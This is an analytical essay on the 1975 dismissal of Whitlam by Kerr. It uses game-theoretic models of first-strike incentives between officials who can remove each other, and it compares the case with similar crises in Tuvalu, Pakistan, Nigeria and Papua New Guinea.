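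But Kerr also wrote that Whitlam had made "a fundamental mistake" in believing that the governor-general would let him govern without supply. If Whitlam's refusal rested on that belief, it was poor evidence of what he would do once Kerr corrected him. Rodan similarly argues that Kerr should have learned from his earlier career as a judge of the Commonwealth Industrial Court that people abandon fixed positions when circumstances change, since no strike would end otherwise.

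The timing also counts against this explanation. Hocking found a passage in Kerr's papers in which he decided to "remain silent" towards Whitlam as early as September, a month before the Senate blocked supply. Whitlam's stubbornness during the crisis therefore cannot have been the original reason. But if Mason's dates are right, Kerr made this decision after Yeend's remark about a race to the palace.

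Kerr also wanted supply passed and a general election held before Christmas. His conduct on the afternoon of 11 November is good evidence of this, because Whitlam was no longer prime minister and could not advise the Queen to recall him. Once Fraser was prime minister, the Senate passed the budget. The House then voted its confidence in Whitlam, and its Speaker went to tell Kerr that he should send for Whitlam to form a government. Kerr dissolved both houses before he saw the Speaker, moving quickly to make sure that nothing prevented the election.

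The election timetable gave Kerr another reason to hurry. In his letter of 17 November, he called 11 November the last day he could act if an election was to be held before Christmas. Mason recalls Kerr saying on the Sunday that the instructions had to go out by Wednesday the 12th. On Mason's version, Kerr had a day to spare, about the length of the warning he decided not to give. Either way, the deadline cannot explain why he said nothing in October, when he still had weeks to act.

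Kerr also had consultations to hide, and a frank conversation with Whitlam could easily have raised the question of whose advice he had been taking. According to Mason, Kerr said that Whitlam had told him not to consult Barwick. When Mason warned that people would criticise him for secretly disregarding that instruction, Kerr answered that Barwick's visit would appear in the published list of the governor-general's engagements, and that this was notice enough.

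Some of Kerr's critics think he was simply protecting his job. An article in The Conversation accuses him of "moral hazard", meaning here that his private interest distorted a public decision. It argues that Kerr took a reckless way out because Whitlam had told him plainly that he would be replaced if he obstructed the government's plans. That overstates the evidence in the letters, where Whitlam's remarks are pointed jokes. But Kerr did have a lot to lose. According to Rodan, before taking the post he had obtained a 50 per cent increase in its salary and a term of ten years instead of the usual five. Like Scullin's letter to Isaacs, the longer term gave no protection against recall.

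Kerr's behaviour after the dismissal doesn't fit this explanation very well, because he evidently could face losing the office once he had used its power. On 11 November he told Charteris that Whitlam might win the election and would then have advice to give the Queen, and that he, Kerr, accepted the consequences. Six days later he was planning to resign if Whitlam won. In a letter of 24 November, Kerr discussed making Whitlam ask the Queen to dismiss him, "for the sake of history", and then resigning before she had to act.

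Kerr most likely wanted an early election and feared recall chiefly because it was the one way Whitlam could stop him from forcing it. He believed Whitlam would refuse an ultimatum, so he saw little to gain by giving one. Fear of recall was a large part of the reason for his secrecy, but he would have had much less to fear from it if he had been prepared to let the crisis run.

### Was the fear justified?

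Kerr's fear of being recalled would have come true only if Whitlam had asked for the recall and the palace had acted before Kerr dismissed him.

Whitlam might well have asked the Queen to recall Kerr, since he had just had Hannah's standby commission withdrawn by the same route. On 11 November his first recorded response to the dismissal was that he must contact the palace, though he didn't say why. When he telephoned Charteris later that day, at 4.15 in the morning in London, he said he was speaking as a "private citizen" and did not ask for any approach to the Queen. By then he had no standing to advise her, so the call is weak evidence of what he would have done while still prime minister.

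Whitlam also had good reasons not to ask the Queen to dismiss Kerr. Twomey thinks he would have suffered a "destructive political backlash" for trying to remove the governor-general in the middle of a crisis. Rodan reports that several people involved at the time, including some of Whitlam's opponents, thought he was unlikely to rush to the palace. But these judgements are about a prime minister who still had other choices. If Kerr had warned him that he would lose office the next day, he might have decided that a backlash was worth risking.

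Hocking argues that the palace had secretly agreed to protect Kerr. *Why was Malcolm Fraser Hidden at Yarralumla* quotes Kerr's papers, in which he recorded Charteris telling him that the palace could "try to delay things". Hocking says that Kerr took this as royal approval to go ahead. She also reports that Sir William Heseltine, the Queen's assistant private secretary in 1975, later said the Queen would not have acted on advice to recall Kerr but would have adopted a "policy of political delay".

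This goes further than Charteris did in his letter, where he promised displeasure and some delay, followed by compliance. Heseltine, as Hocking reports him, leaves out the compliance. The two statements agree in practice if the government would have run out of money before the delay ended. But Hocking was writing before the archives released the letters, so she relied on Kerr's account of what Charteris had told him. According to The Conversation, Kerr's journal also records that he, Charles and Charteris all acknowledged that the Queen would have to take the prime minister's advice if she became involved.

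Heseltine's own interviews concern a delay in dismissing Whitlam, and neither shows what the palace would have done with a request for recall. In *Buckingham Palace Regrets* (2001), he says that the Queen would have advised Kerr to "play out the situation a little longer" before the dismissal, and that he was surprised Kerr had not consulted her. He repeated the point about waiting in a 2020 interview with *The Australian*, the Australian Monarchist League's source, though by then he thought it "very proper" of Kerr not to have asked her.

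Twomey reads Charteris's reply as a description of the palace's routine that gave Kerr no comfort. Kerr's letter of 20 November supports her reading, since in it he described his fear that a delay would leave him "impotent". Her reading also fits the rest of the correspondence better, because Charteris repeatedly urged restraint. On 4 November he told Kerr that the reserve powers were valuable because they moderated politicians' behaviour, and that Kerr should use them only when there was "demonstrably no other course".

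Some evidence still supports Hocking. Kerr later wrote to Sir Walter Crocker, the lieutenant-governor of South Australia, that he "never had any doubt" about the palace's attitude to his possible recall. He had also discussed that possibility with the Queen's son and her private secretary while concealing his thinking from the prime minister, the one person entitled to advise on it. In an extract from her book on the letters, Hocking describes how the palace asked to see the manuscript of Kerr's memoirs in 1978, and how the Queen's new private secretary then thanked him for being "so scrupulous" in leaving out his informal exchanges with Charteris. Those exchanges plainly embarrassed the palace, but that does not prove it planned to protect Kerr, and in his remark to Crocker, Kerr did not specify what the palace's attitude was.

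Rodan concludes from Charteris's letter that Kerr's defence is on "shaky ground", because Kerr now knew that he could remove Whitlam more easily than Whitlam could remove him. An article in Pearls and Irritations argues the opposite, that Kerr learned from the letter that the Queen would eventually have to give way, and so ruled out warning Whitlam. Both readings are partly right, because Kerr had little reason to expect the palace to complete a recall within a day, but better reason to expect that a request for one would make any later dismissal look like self-defence.

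### What might a warning have produced?

Whether a warning would have let Whitlam seek Kerr's recall depends on how much time Kerr gave him. Twenty-four hours would have been enough to send written advice to London, but an ultimatum in Kerr's study would have left no time for it. Rodan suggests that Kerr could have brought two letters to the meeting, one dismissing Whitlam and the other advising a general election, ready for Whitlam to sign. If Whitlam had signed the second, Kerr would not have needed the first. Mason says he had proposed much the same thing two nights before the meeting, without the second letter.

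The weakest point in Kerr's defence is that the danger of recall doesn't explain why he couldn't give Whitlam five minutes to think, though it is a fair reason for refusing him a day. Whitlam might have asked for longer, as Mason foresaw, but Kerr could then have said no and handed over the dismissal without involving the Queen any more than he did.

Whitlam might have chosen the election. In September Kerr thought that Whitlam would eventually advise one, supposing that he would "rather go to the people as Prime Minister" after pinning the blame on Fraser. By November Whitlam was telling Kerr that he would not, but he believed that Kerr would not act. An election on the same date with Whitlam still in office would have given Kerr most of what he wanted and spared him much of the accusation that he had taken sides. Whitlam might not have won it, though. In the election held on 13 December,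 Fraser's coalition won a 55-seat majority.

An earlier warning might have helped the two sides compromise, as they were closer on dates than their speeches suggested. Kerr wrote in his letter of 30 September that Whitlam planned to hold a half-Senate election, present the budget again and, if the Senate still refused it, probably advise an election for both houses, which could not take place before February 1976. In his letter of 6 November, Kerr wrote that Fraser had offered on 3 November to accept a House election alongside the half-Senate election, as late as the end of May or the beginning of June. Fraser's offer allowed a later House election than Whitlam's own plan might have produced. Whitlam rejected it within the hour because he would not call a House election on the Senate's orders, whatever the date.

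Palace officials thought Fraser's side would weaken first. The Canberra Times' *Letters describe country on collision course of historic proportions* quotes Charteris suggesting on 4 November that Fraser might "look for a way of retreat" if public opinion kept moving against him. Heseltine later said a day or two more would probably have been enough. Fraser always maintained that his senators would have held firm, and he told Kerr so on 6 November.

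If Charteris and Heseltine were right, a warning could have made Whitlam more willing to compromise and Fraser less so. News of an ultimatum would probably have reached the opposition, and no senator would have given way once he knew that the governor-general was about to force an election. Kerr doesn't seem to have made this argument against warning Whitlam.

Sir Paul Hasluck, Kerr's predecessor and a former minister in governments led by Whitlam's opponents, believed he would have avoided the crisis by talking to Whitlam much earlier. Rodan reports that Heseltine agreed. Whitlam respected Hasluck, who thought a governor-general should warn and advise before using any constitutional power. But Hasluck made the claim ten years later and had never faced such a crisis himself, and the Senate would have blocked the budget whoever was governor-general.

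Kerr feared being recalled, and giving Whitlam a long warning would have made that more likely than silence did. Until 11 November, Whitlam had no pressing reason to seek a recall, because he thought he had nothing to fear from Kerr. Kerr suspected that Whitlam didn't think him strong enough to act. Whitlam seems to have assumed that Kerr would give in to the ministers who had chosen him, as Lord Stanley had feared governors-general would, and Kerr did nothing to correct that assumption. Towards the end of the crisis, Whitlam told Kerr that the only way to get an election was for Kerr to dismiss him, if he was willing "to do a Sir Philip Game". Kerr made no comment, by his own account.

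## Why can mutual removal reward whoever acts first?

Two people who can each end the other's career will feel some pressure to move early, even if they are calmer than Kerr and Whitlam, so character alone does not explain the ambush of 1975. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed a far more dangerous version of this problem during the Cold War, when American strategists feared that one superpower might launch a nuclear attack mainly because it expected one from the other.

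### The burglar and the householder

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a fight that neither wanted. The paper, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling notes that two business partners have the same problem if either could run off with the joint assets.

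Schelling used a simple game to test whether these fears multiply, so that a small suspicion on each side grows into a large one. Peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also had a known chance of attacking when it had no good reason to, perhaps by mistake. When that chance was 20 per cent on both sides, the fears did not grow, because both sides could see that holding back was worth 0.64 to each and attacking only 0.4. When he raised the chance to 80 per cent for one side only, the other did better to attack, and the more erratic side, foreseeing this, did better to attack as well. With these payoffs, a side does better to attack once the other's chance of attacking exceeds 50 per cent.

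If both sides know the risks, then, the result is all or nothing. Schelling got a gradual spiral only by adding nervousness or an unreliable warning system. A radar crew that wants to miss fewer bombers has to react to weaker signals, so it will also mistake more seagulls for bombers. That gives the other side more reason to fear an attack launched by mistake, and it may start reacting to weaker signals too. Governors-general and prime ministers rely on gossip, officials' hints and jokes before dinner, which are even easier to misread than radar.

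Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, assume that neither side knows how much the other would mind a conflict, which produces a spiral without any nervousness. A few people would attack even a peaceful opponent. Fear of meeting one of them makes slightly less aggressive people attack too, and fear of those people makes still others attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss people suffer by attacking varies evenly from 0 to 1, that catching a peaceful opponent unprepared brings a gain of 0.1, and that being caught unprepared brings a loss of 0.8. Only one person in ten would then attack an opponent sure to be peaceful, but by Baliga and Sjöström's formula, a third of people end up attacking. If the loss from being caught unprepared is more than 1, everybody attacks.

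### How far the comparison holds

A governor-general and a prime minister may both prefer a settlement to a fight. But each can remove the other, one by dismissal and the other by recall, and neither can be sure what the other intends. The governor-general has the advantage because a dismissal takes only a signature, while a recall takes days or weeks. A governor-general who is ready to act will therefore remove the prime minister first. The prime minister can succeed only if the governor-general hesitates or does not know that a recall is under way.

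Schelling argued that a balance between two armed opponents is stable only if neither can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. Gunfighters would have little reason to draw early if each were sure to live long enough to return fire. A dismissed prime minister can retaliate only by winning the next election, whereas a governor-general who hears of a pending recall can still dismiss the prime minister.

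*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) finds that opponents who move in turn can often keep the peace more easily than opponents who move simultaneously, provided they seldom misread each other. Whoever moves first gains nothing by aggression, because the other side sees it and responds in kind. This result does not carry over here, because a dismissed prime minister cannot respond in kind. The paper's finding that peace needs trust on both sides does apply. Even a governor-general known to be well-meaning can end up in a race to act first if they distrust the prime minister, because the prime minister will expect them to act on that distrust.

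The comparison also fails because waiting has different results in the two cases. In a nuclear standoff, both sides have peace for as long as neither acts. In a supply crisis, the government is running out of money, so waiting does not give the governor-general a peaceful outcome. The governor-general needs the prime minister to give way, and has to decide whether to tell him so.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon doubts that mutual fear alone would start a war between two states that both wanted peace, because they could talk to each other. He is more concerned about promises that nobody can enforce. A gunslinger who would most like to shoot his rival in the back cannot reassure him by promising not to. A prime minister's promise not to seek the governor-general's recall has the same weakness, and so does a governor-general's promise not to dismiss the prime minister.

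Fearon shows that two such rivals can reach a deal that both would keep only if the advantage of striking first is small enough. This advantage is the difference between a side's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second. It must be smaller than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of what is at stake. In the race to the palace, a governor-general who moves first is certain to win, while one who lets the prime minister move first wins only if the recall comes too late. The difference is the chance that a recall succeeds in time. A truce is therefore more likely to last when recalls are slow, or when both people would lose a lot by fighting.

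### Warning or surprise?

Even talking can be risky. In Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, the Russians refused to compromise because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese could have tried to change their minds by explaining how they planned to win, but that might have spoiled the plan. Kerr had a similar problem with Whitlam, who did not believe he would act but could have sought his removal if warned.

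A simple model makes the choice easier to see. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. It uses three quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a prime minister who receives a warning concedes, for example by advising an election. A concession is worth 1 to the governor-general.
- *r* is the chance that a prime minister who does not concede secures a recall in time. This outcome is worth 0 to the governor-general.
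- *s* is the value to the governor-general of dismissing the prime minister, whether by surprise or after a recall has failed. It is less than 1, since a dismissal is more divisive than a concession.

A warning leads to a concession with probability *p*. Otherwise the prime minister seeks a recall, and if that fails the governor-general dismisses him. The two courses are therefore worth:

value of warning = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*s*

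value of surprise = *s*

Setting the value of warning above the value of surprise and taking (1 − *r*)*s* from both sides leaves *p*(1 − (1 − *r*)*s*) > *rs*. So a warning is better when:

*p* > *rs* / (1 − (1 − *r*)*s*)

If *s* is 0.6 and a recall has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding in time, the governor-general should warn only if the chance of a concession is above about 55 per cent. If the recall has a 10 per cent chance, the threshold falls to 13 per cent. The table gives the threshold for other values.

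| Value of dismissal (*s*) | Recall unlikely in time (*r* = 0.1) | Even chance (*r* = 0.5) | Recall likely in time (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

A slower recall makes warning easier at every value of *s*. But a governor-general who sees little wrong with dismissal is hard to persuade to give a warning, even when recall is slow.

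A governor-general who gives no warning can dismiss the prime minister however quickly the palace would grant a recall, so the value of a surprise dismissal does not depend on *r*. In this model, the threat of recall only lowers the value of warning the prime minister first. But only a warning can produce a concession, which is the best result available. Suppose a warning has an even chance of producing a concession, and a dismissal is worth 0.6. Warning is then worth 0.77 if recall is slow (*r* = 0.1) and 0.56 if it is fast (*r* = 0.8), so the governor-general chooses a surprise dismissal when recall is fast.

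Lawyers usually expect a governor-general to be able both to warn a prime minister and to dismiss one. LSJ's *The guardian of the constitution* considers a prime minister who tries to keep governing without calling an election when one is due. It expects the governor-general to advise and warn first, and to dismiss the prime minister only if they persist. That is the right order, but it assumes that the governor-general will still be in office after giving the warning. Ken Parish, writing for Club Troppo, accepts that convention requires a warning but still thinks Kerr "would have been a mug" to give Whitlam one.

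An ultimatum on the spot, of the kind Mason says he proposed to Kerr, brings *r* close to zero, so almost any chance of a concession justifies it. But a prime minister who has no time to consult colleagues may be less likely to concede. If *s* is still 0.6 and the ultimatum has only a 20 per cent chance of working, it is worth 0.68. A day's notice that raised the chance of a concession to 50 per cent would be better only if the chance of a recall within the day stayed below 40 per cent.

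### When would a prime minister strike first?

A prime minister who suspects that dismissal is coming could ask for the governor-general's recall before receiving any warning. Schelling's general rule for such decisions is to strike when the odds that the other side will attack exceed the loss from a needless attack divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. If the first loss is a third of the second, striking makes sense once the odds of being attacked pass one to three, which is a one-in-four chance.

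For a prime minister, the cost of a needless recall is mostly political. Colleagues, newspapers and voters would want to know why he had removed the umpire in the middle of a dispute. Call this cost *k*, and set the value of staying in office at 1. If the governor-general was about to dismiss him, an early request saves his job with probability *r*, so it gains him *r* − *k*. If the governor-general had no such plan, he has paid *k* for nothing. Early recall is then worthwhile when his suspicion, *q*, satisfies:

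*q* > *k* / *r*

With *k* at 0.3 and *r* at 0.8, he should act once he puts the chance of dismissal at 37.5 per cent. With *r* at 0.1 he should never act, however suspicious he is, because the political damage would outweigh his small chance of success. Political damage and slow procedure therefore both restrain him, and enough political damage can deter him even if the palace acts fairly quickly.

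The prime minister's request might also provoke the dismissal he fears. Once the palace asks for a response, a governor-general who had not thought of dismissing him may have a reason to consider it. If the prime minister expected the governor-general to respond by dismissing him whenever they could, his threshold in the same example would rise from 37.5 to 50 per cent.

A warning removes most of this restraint. A prime minister with only a vague suspicion may reasonably wait, but once the governor-general names a deadline, he knows he will be dismissed unless he gives way. If he will not concede, dismissal is almost certain, and he should seek a recall whenever *r* is greater than *k*. If he might concede, he will compare the value of conceding with the value of seeking a recall. Suppose fighting an election from office is worth 0.4 to him and *k* is 0.3. If *r* is 0.8, seeking a recall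 is worth 0.5, so he seeks one. If *r* is 0.1, it is worth −0.2, so he calls the election.

Fast recall is therefore worse for a governor-general than the table suggests, because it makes a concession less likely as well as raising the chance of concession needed to justify a warning. Slow recall is better than the table suggests. If seeking a recall would hurt the prime minister more than it helped, he would not seek one, even if he refused to concede. He would wait to be dismissed, and the governor-general would lose nothing by having warned him.

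Schelling noticed that giving up the means of surprise can be an advantage. If two distrustful partners want separate padlocks on a shared vault and one cannot afford his, the other should buy it for him. Similarly, prime ministers would have less reason to seek an early recall if everyone believed the governor-general could not dismiss them without notice. But the governor-general could be recalled during the notice period, so few people would choose to give up surprise first.

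### What surprise costs, and what a failed recall changes

In the model, a dismissal is worth the same with or without a warning, which is hard to believe. Many people who think a governor-general had the right to dismiss a prime minister will still object to an ambush. If surprise lowers the value of a dismissal from 0.6 to 0.4, while a dismissal after a failed recall is still worth 0.6, a governor-general facing a fast recall (*r* = 0.8) needs a 32 per cent chance of a concession to justify a warning, down from 55 per cent. If surprise lowers the value to 0.12 or less, warning is at least as good whatever the chance of a concession. With a slow recall (*r* = 0.1), the same is true at 0.54 or less.

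A failed attempt at recall could also raise or lower the value of a later dismissal, and it is hard to say which. Some people would see the attempt as proof that the prime minister meant to escape any check on his conduct. If that made dismissal worth 0.8, a governor-general facing a slow recall should always warn. Others would see the dismissal as self-defence by the governor-general, and Kerr's fear of being left "impotent" amounts to giving such a dismissal no value. If it has no value, the threshold is *s*, here 0.6, whatever the value of *r*, so slowing the recall would not make a warning safer.

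Dismissing the prime minister seems more like self-defence when the governor-general has kept quiet beforehand. That reading would be less convincing if the governor-general had already given the prime minister a written deadline, because anyone could check that the decision came before the request for recall.

Nor can the governor-general know *s* in advance. Twomey describes the "enormous risk" of the 1975 dismissal in *Parliament, the Executive and ViceRegal Reserve Powers*. Parliament had to pass supply that same day, before its dissolution, or the dismissal would have caused the financial crisis it was meant to prevent. Surprise may have helped, since a government that knew what was coming would have had time to look for ways to hold up its own budget. Secrecy would have had this practical advantage even if Whitlam had had no way to remove Kerr.

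Estimating *p* is harder still. A governor-general who says nothing never learns how the prime minister would have answered, so staying silent can seem justified even if it was a mistake. Vague conventions add to the uncertainty. Davidson discusses an argument by the Canadian political scientist Bruce Hicks that a more predictable governor-general would cause less speculation and a weaker sense of crisis. This is probably right when a recall is slow or difficult. When it is quick and easy, a prime minister who knows exactly when the governor-general would dismiss them can ask for the recall first.

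Talking could help with some of this. Baliga and Sjöström show that exchanging messages can make peace almost certain, even where fear would otherwise lead everyone to attack, so long as very few people would attack a peaceful opponent. Anyone can lie, but the messages still work because people who want to match the other side's action have a reason to reveal something about themselves. In their model, though, sending a message carries no penalty and gives the other side no new opportunity, whereas a governor-general who mentions dismissal may give the prime minister time to act. Talking early, before either has much reason to strike, would be closer to their model.

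Mutual removal does not start a crisis by itself. Fearon makes a similar point about July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first but had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such an advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle, because it leaves fewer agreements that both sides would keep. Australian governors-general and prime ministers had been able to remove each other for 45 years before Kerr dismissed Whitlam, and only a dispute over supply made either of them think seriously about acting first.

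## What happened in other crises between a government and a holder of reserve powers?

Tuvalu's 2013 crisis began with a by-election. In August the prime minister, Willy Telavi, tried to remove the governor-general, Sir Iakoba Italeli, and Italeli dismissed Telavi, all within about a day. No other crisis has come as close to a race between a prime minister and a governor-general to remove each other. The case also tests the argument that a fast recall discourages warnings. If the argument is right, holders of reserve powers whom a government can easily remove should tend to act without notice, while those it can't remove should be freer to announce their plans.

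### Tuvalu, 2013

The finance minister's death in December 2012 left Telavi with seven of the 15 seats in parliament, the same number as the opposition. He put off the by-election for almost six months, until the High Court stepped in. The opposition won it on 28 June 2013 and had a majority. Telavi then declined to call parliament, which he said had to meet only once a year. The rest happened in five weeks:

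- 3 July: Italeli, acting without the cabinet's advice, summons parliament for 30 July.
- 30 July: Parliament meets. A government motion for a dissolution fails, and the health minister resigns his seat.
- 31 July: The Speaker, Sir Kamuta Latasi, adjourns parliament until somebody fills the empty seat. This blocks a motion of no confidence.
- 1 August: Italeli summons parliament again, for the next day, and the High Court upholds both of his summonses.
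- 1 August, or possibly early on 2 August: Telavi announces that he is removing Italeli, and Italeli dismisses Telavi, naming the opposition leader, Enele Sopoaga, as caretaker.
- 2 August: The motion of no confidence passes with eight votes.
- 3 August: Parliament elects Sopoaga prime minister. He takes the oath on 5 August.

Reports disagree about whether Telavi or Italeli acted first to remove the other. In RNZ's *Tensions rise in Tuvalu as parliament meets against PM's wishes* (2013), the opposition member Taukelina Finikaso says that Telavi had already announced he would remove Italeli. The news agency AFP reports that Italeli dismissed Telavi first, and that Telavi wrote to the Queen in response.

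Pacific Media Watch's *TUVALU* (2013) gives Telavi's account. After learning that Italeli had summoned parliament, Telavi tried to see him, but gathered from security staff that Italeli had no time for him. He went back to his cabinet, which decided to remove Italeli. Telavi said Italeli was "no longer in cooperation with the government". He didn't mention having been dismissed by then, which would be an odd omission if he had been.

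The most likely order seems to be that Telavi announced Italeli's removal, Italeli then dismissed him, and the letter to London followed. All three accounts are consistent with this order, but none gives a time for any of these steps.

The order matters because, if Telavi had already been lawfully dismissed when he sent the letter, he wrote it as a private citizen. Even if he wrote before the dismissal, the palace had good reason to ask who was prime minister before acting. A source in Italeli's office told AFP that Italeli remained governor-general until the Queen confirmed his removal, which she never did.

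The palace could not have waited long, though. Under Tuvalu's 1986 constitution, the prime minister can have the governor-general removed "with or without cause", after consulting members of parliament in confidence. A head of state who does not act on binding advice within seven days is treated as having followed it, and the adviser can shorten that period by certifying that the matter is urgent. This rule seems to cover the monarch as well as the governor-general. If it does, Telavi needed to stay in office for a week at most, but he lost the vote of confidence within a day or two. He may also have skipped the required consultation, since he spoke of deciding with his cabinet but did not mention consulting the members, eight of whom wanted him gone.

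Italeli doesn't seem to have warned Telavi that he might dismiss him. But on 3 July Italeli had shown that he would act against the government's wishes, and he had given nearly four weeks' notice of the sitting that threatened the government. As far as is known, Telavi didn't try to have him recalled in those weeks, although de Valera had needed less time to get McNeill's departure announced. Telavi apparently hoped to survive the sitting, and turned on Italeli only when the dissolution had failed and the Speaker's adjournment was about to fail. This is consistent with a prime minister expecting a recall to be politically damaging.

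Telavi also had some reason to think Italeli would stop short of dismissing him. In RNZ's *Tuvalu's former prime minister stands by recent actions* (2013), Telavi says that when one of the islands had earlier asked for help, Italeli replied that he had no reserve powers that would let him help. Telavi asked, "Why didn't he mention that he got reserve powers this time, to remove me?" Kerr similarly surprised Whitlam, but Telavi had apparently heard that Italeli had denied having reserve powers.

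Italeli may not have needed to dismiss Telavi. In the High Court of Tuvalu's *Parliamentary Rules of Procedure; ex parte Originating Summons by Attorney General* (2013), the chief justice, Gordon Ward, ruled that the Speaker could not use a vacant seat as a reason to refuse a confidence debate. He added that the motion needed a majority of all the seats, including vacant ones. That meant eight votes, and the opposition had exactly eight. Telavi was therefore going to lose office once parliament met and the Speaker obeyed the ruling.

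The dismissal made it harder for Telavi's side to obstruct the vote. Italeli sent letters announcing the dismissal to every member of parliament and to the police commissioner. Sopoaga says in RNZ's *Motion of no confidence debate underway in Tuvalu* (2013) that Italeli appointed him specifically to see the motion through. The dismissal also weakened any advice from Telavi to the Queen, whether or not Italeli intended this.

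The dismissal had the weakest legal basis of Italeli's acts. The constitution lists the ways a prime minister loses office, including resignation, defeat on a motion of no confidence and removal for physical or mental incapacity. Dismissal for obstructing parliament is not on the list. Defending the dismissal would require arguing that a reserve power survives outside the list, which Telavi denied.

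RNZ's *New Tuvalu government waits on a legal decision* (2013) reports that the attorney general had asked the High Court whether each removal was legal. Ward had postponed two of the five requested declarations until other parties could be heard, and those two probably concerned the removals. The new government then lost interest, as did Telavi, who said he would not be following the result. No ruling followed, so the best modern example of mutual removal left the law unchanged.

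### Pakistan, 1953

Malik Ghulam Mohammad, the governor-general of Pakistan, gave his prime minister, Khwaja Nazimuddin, no such interval. Yusuf Zaman, a barrister writing in *Criterion Quarterly*, says that on 17 April 1953 Ghulam Mohammad called Nazimuddin and the cabinet to his residence in Karachi, complained briefly about the government's performance and asked for Nazimuddin's resignation. Nazimuddin refused, pointing out that the assembly had passed his budget a few days earlier. Ghulam Mohammad dismissed him on the spot, less than half an hour after the meeting began.

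Time magazine reported instead that Nazimuddin was about to board the 5:30 train at Karachi station when Ghulam Mohammad telephoned to say he had been dismissed. That call may actually have been the summons to the meeting. In both versions, Nazimuddin got no warning he could use. When he was asked to resign, his only alternative was dismissal.

Nazimuddin then tried to have Ghulam Mohammad removed, which Twomey counts as a failed attempt. Like Whitlam on the afternoon of his dismissal, Nazimuddin was no longer prime minister when he tried.

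Zaman adds that Ghulam Mohammad's side had prepared for the attempt. Troops were on the streets of Karachi and armed police surrounded the prime minister's house. Somebody had disconnected the official telephones of Nazimuddin and his loyal ministers and suspended the overseas telegraph, to stop him cabling Buckingham Palace. Zaman relies on a memoir by Masarrat Hussain Zuberi for all of this. The call in *Time*'s story doesn't contradict the account, because a station telephone was not one of the official lines. But a single memoir is weak evidence that the lines were cut, and weaker evidence of the motive, because an organiser of a coup would want to silence a prime minister even without worrying about the Queen.

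If the story is true, Ghulam Mohammad guarded against recall by making it physically impossible for Nazimuddin to request it. Few governors-general could do that, but he had the support of the army's commander, General Ayub Khan, and the defence secretary, Iskander Mirza, who were both supposed to answer to Nazimuddin.

Pakistan's governor-general was also unusually powerful. Flasiński (2018), in *„Marzy mi się Lew Boży”. Kryzys ustrojowy w Pakistanie 1953–1955*, explains that Lord Mountbatten, the last British viceroy, had shaped the office's powers to suit himself because he hoped to be governor-general of both India and Pakistan. Pakistan's governors-general could legislate by decree, and 376 decrees and 160 acts of parliament became law between 1947 and 1956.

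Nazimuddin had himself been governor-general from 1948 to 1951, when he kept out of politics. He had also accepted Ghulam Mohammad as his successor, reluctantly by Zaman's account. Like Whitlam, he was dismissed by a governor-general he had a say in choosing.

The next prime minister, Mohammad Ali Bogra, led a move in the Constituent Assembly in 1954 to cut back the governor-general's powers. Ghulam Mohammad dissolved the assembly, which had nearly finished writing a constitution, and the Federal Court upheld him by four votes to one. He brought Ayub Khan and Mirza into the cabinet. Strokes had by then left his speech almost unintelligible, but Bogra was too weak to remove him. He left office in August 1955, when Mirza and Ayub Khan decided that he had to, and Mirza replaced him.

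A Pakistani prime minister could formally have the governor-general recalled, but in practice the generals decided. Flasiński treats these two years as the effective end of Pakistan's democracy. They are also the best evidence for Hamer's defence of quick recall.

### Western Nigeria, 1962

Sir Adesoji Aderemi, the governor of Nigeria's Western Region, had a better case than Ghulam Mohammad. The regional constitution let him dismiss the premier if it appeared to him that the premier had lost the support of a majority in the House of Assembly. In May 1962 the ruling Action Group split between its leader, Obafemi Awolowo, and the premier, Samuel Akintola. Aderemi received a letter against Akintola signed by 66 of the House's 124 members. On 21 May he dismissed Akintola and appointed Dauda Adegbenro.

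Akintola knew his position was in danger because his party had already told him to resign. But a warning from the governor might also have given him a few days to test his support in the House. Akintola maintained that only a vote there could show he had lost his majority.

When the House met on 25 May to vote on the new government, members fought on the floor and police used tear gas. Four days later the federal parliament, which the Action Group's opponents controlled, declared a state of emergency. A federal administrator ran the region for the rest of the year in place of the governor and both claimants to the premiership. Akintola returned as premier at the start of 1963, and Aderemi permanently lost the governorship at about the same time.

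The courts disagreed about whether Aderemi had acted lawfully. Nigeria's Federal Supreme Court held that he needed a vote in the House. In May 1963 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Nigeria's final court of appeal, held that he could rely on other evidence, including the letter. Akintola's supporters in the legislature promptly amended the regional constitution, retroactively to 1960, to require a vote. Aderemi lost his office in the dispute with Akintola, even though he had dismissed Akintola first and the Privy Council ruled for him.

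Federal politicians, whom neither man could remove, made the decisive intervention. When two officials can dismiss each other, someone more powerful than both may settle the dispute.

### Papua New Guinea, 2011

The 2011 crisis in Papua New Guinea began with a dispute over who was prime minister, not with an attempt by the governor-general, Sir Michael Ogio, to dismiss one. In August, while the prime minister, Sir Michael Somare, was recovering from a long illness, parliament declared his post vacant and elected Peter O'Neill. On 12 December the Supreme Court ruled by three to two that O'Neill's election was unlawful and that Somare was still prime minister. O'Neill had the support of most members of parliament and refused to step down, so the country had two men claiming to be prime minister, each with his own cabinet and police commissioner.

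On 14 December Ogio followed the court's ruling and swore in Somare's ministers. O'Neill's side suspended Ogio the same day. The Speaker, Jeffrey Nape, an ally of O'Neill, became acting governor-general and swore O'Neill in. On 19 December Ogio recognised O'Neill as prime minister. He blamed bad legal advice for his earlier decision and got his post back.

Lord Stanley predicted in 1931 that a governor-general who could be removed would have to give in or go. Ogio did both within five days. O'Neill did not have to wait for London, because the suspension took effect at home and a friendly substitute was available at once. The palace therefore had no time for tactical delay.

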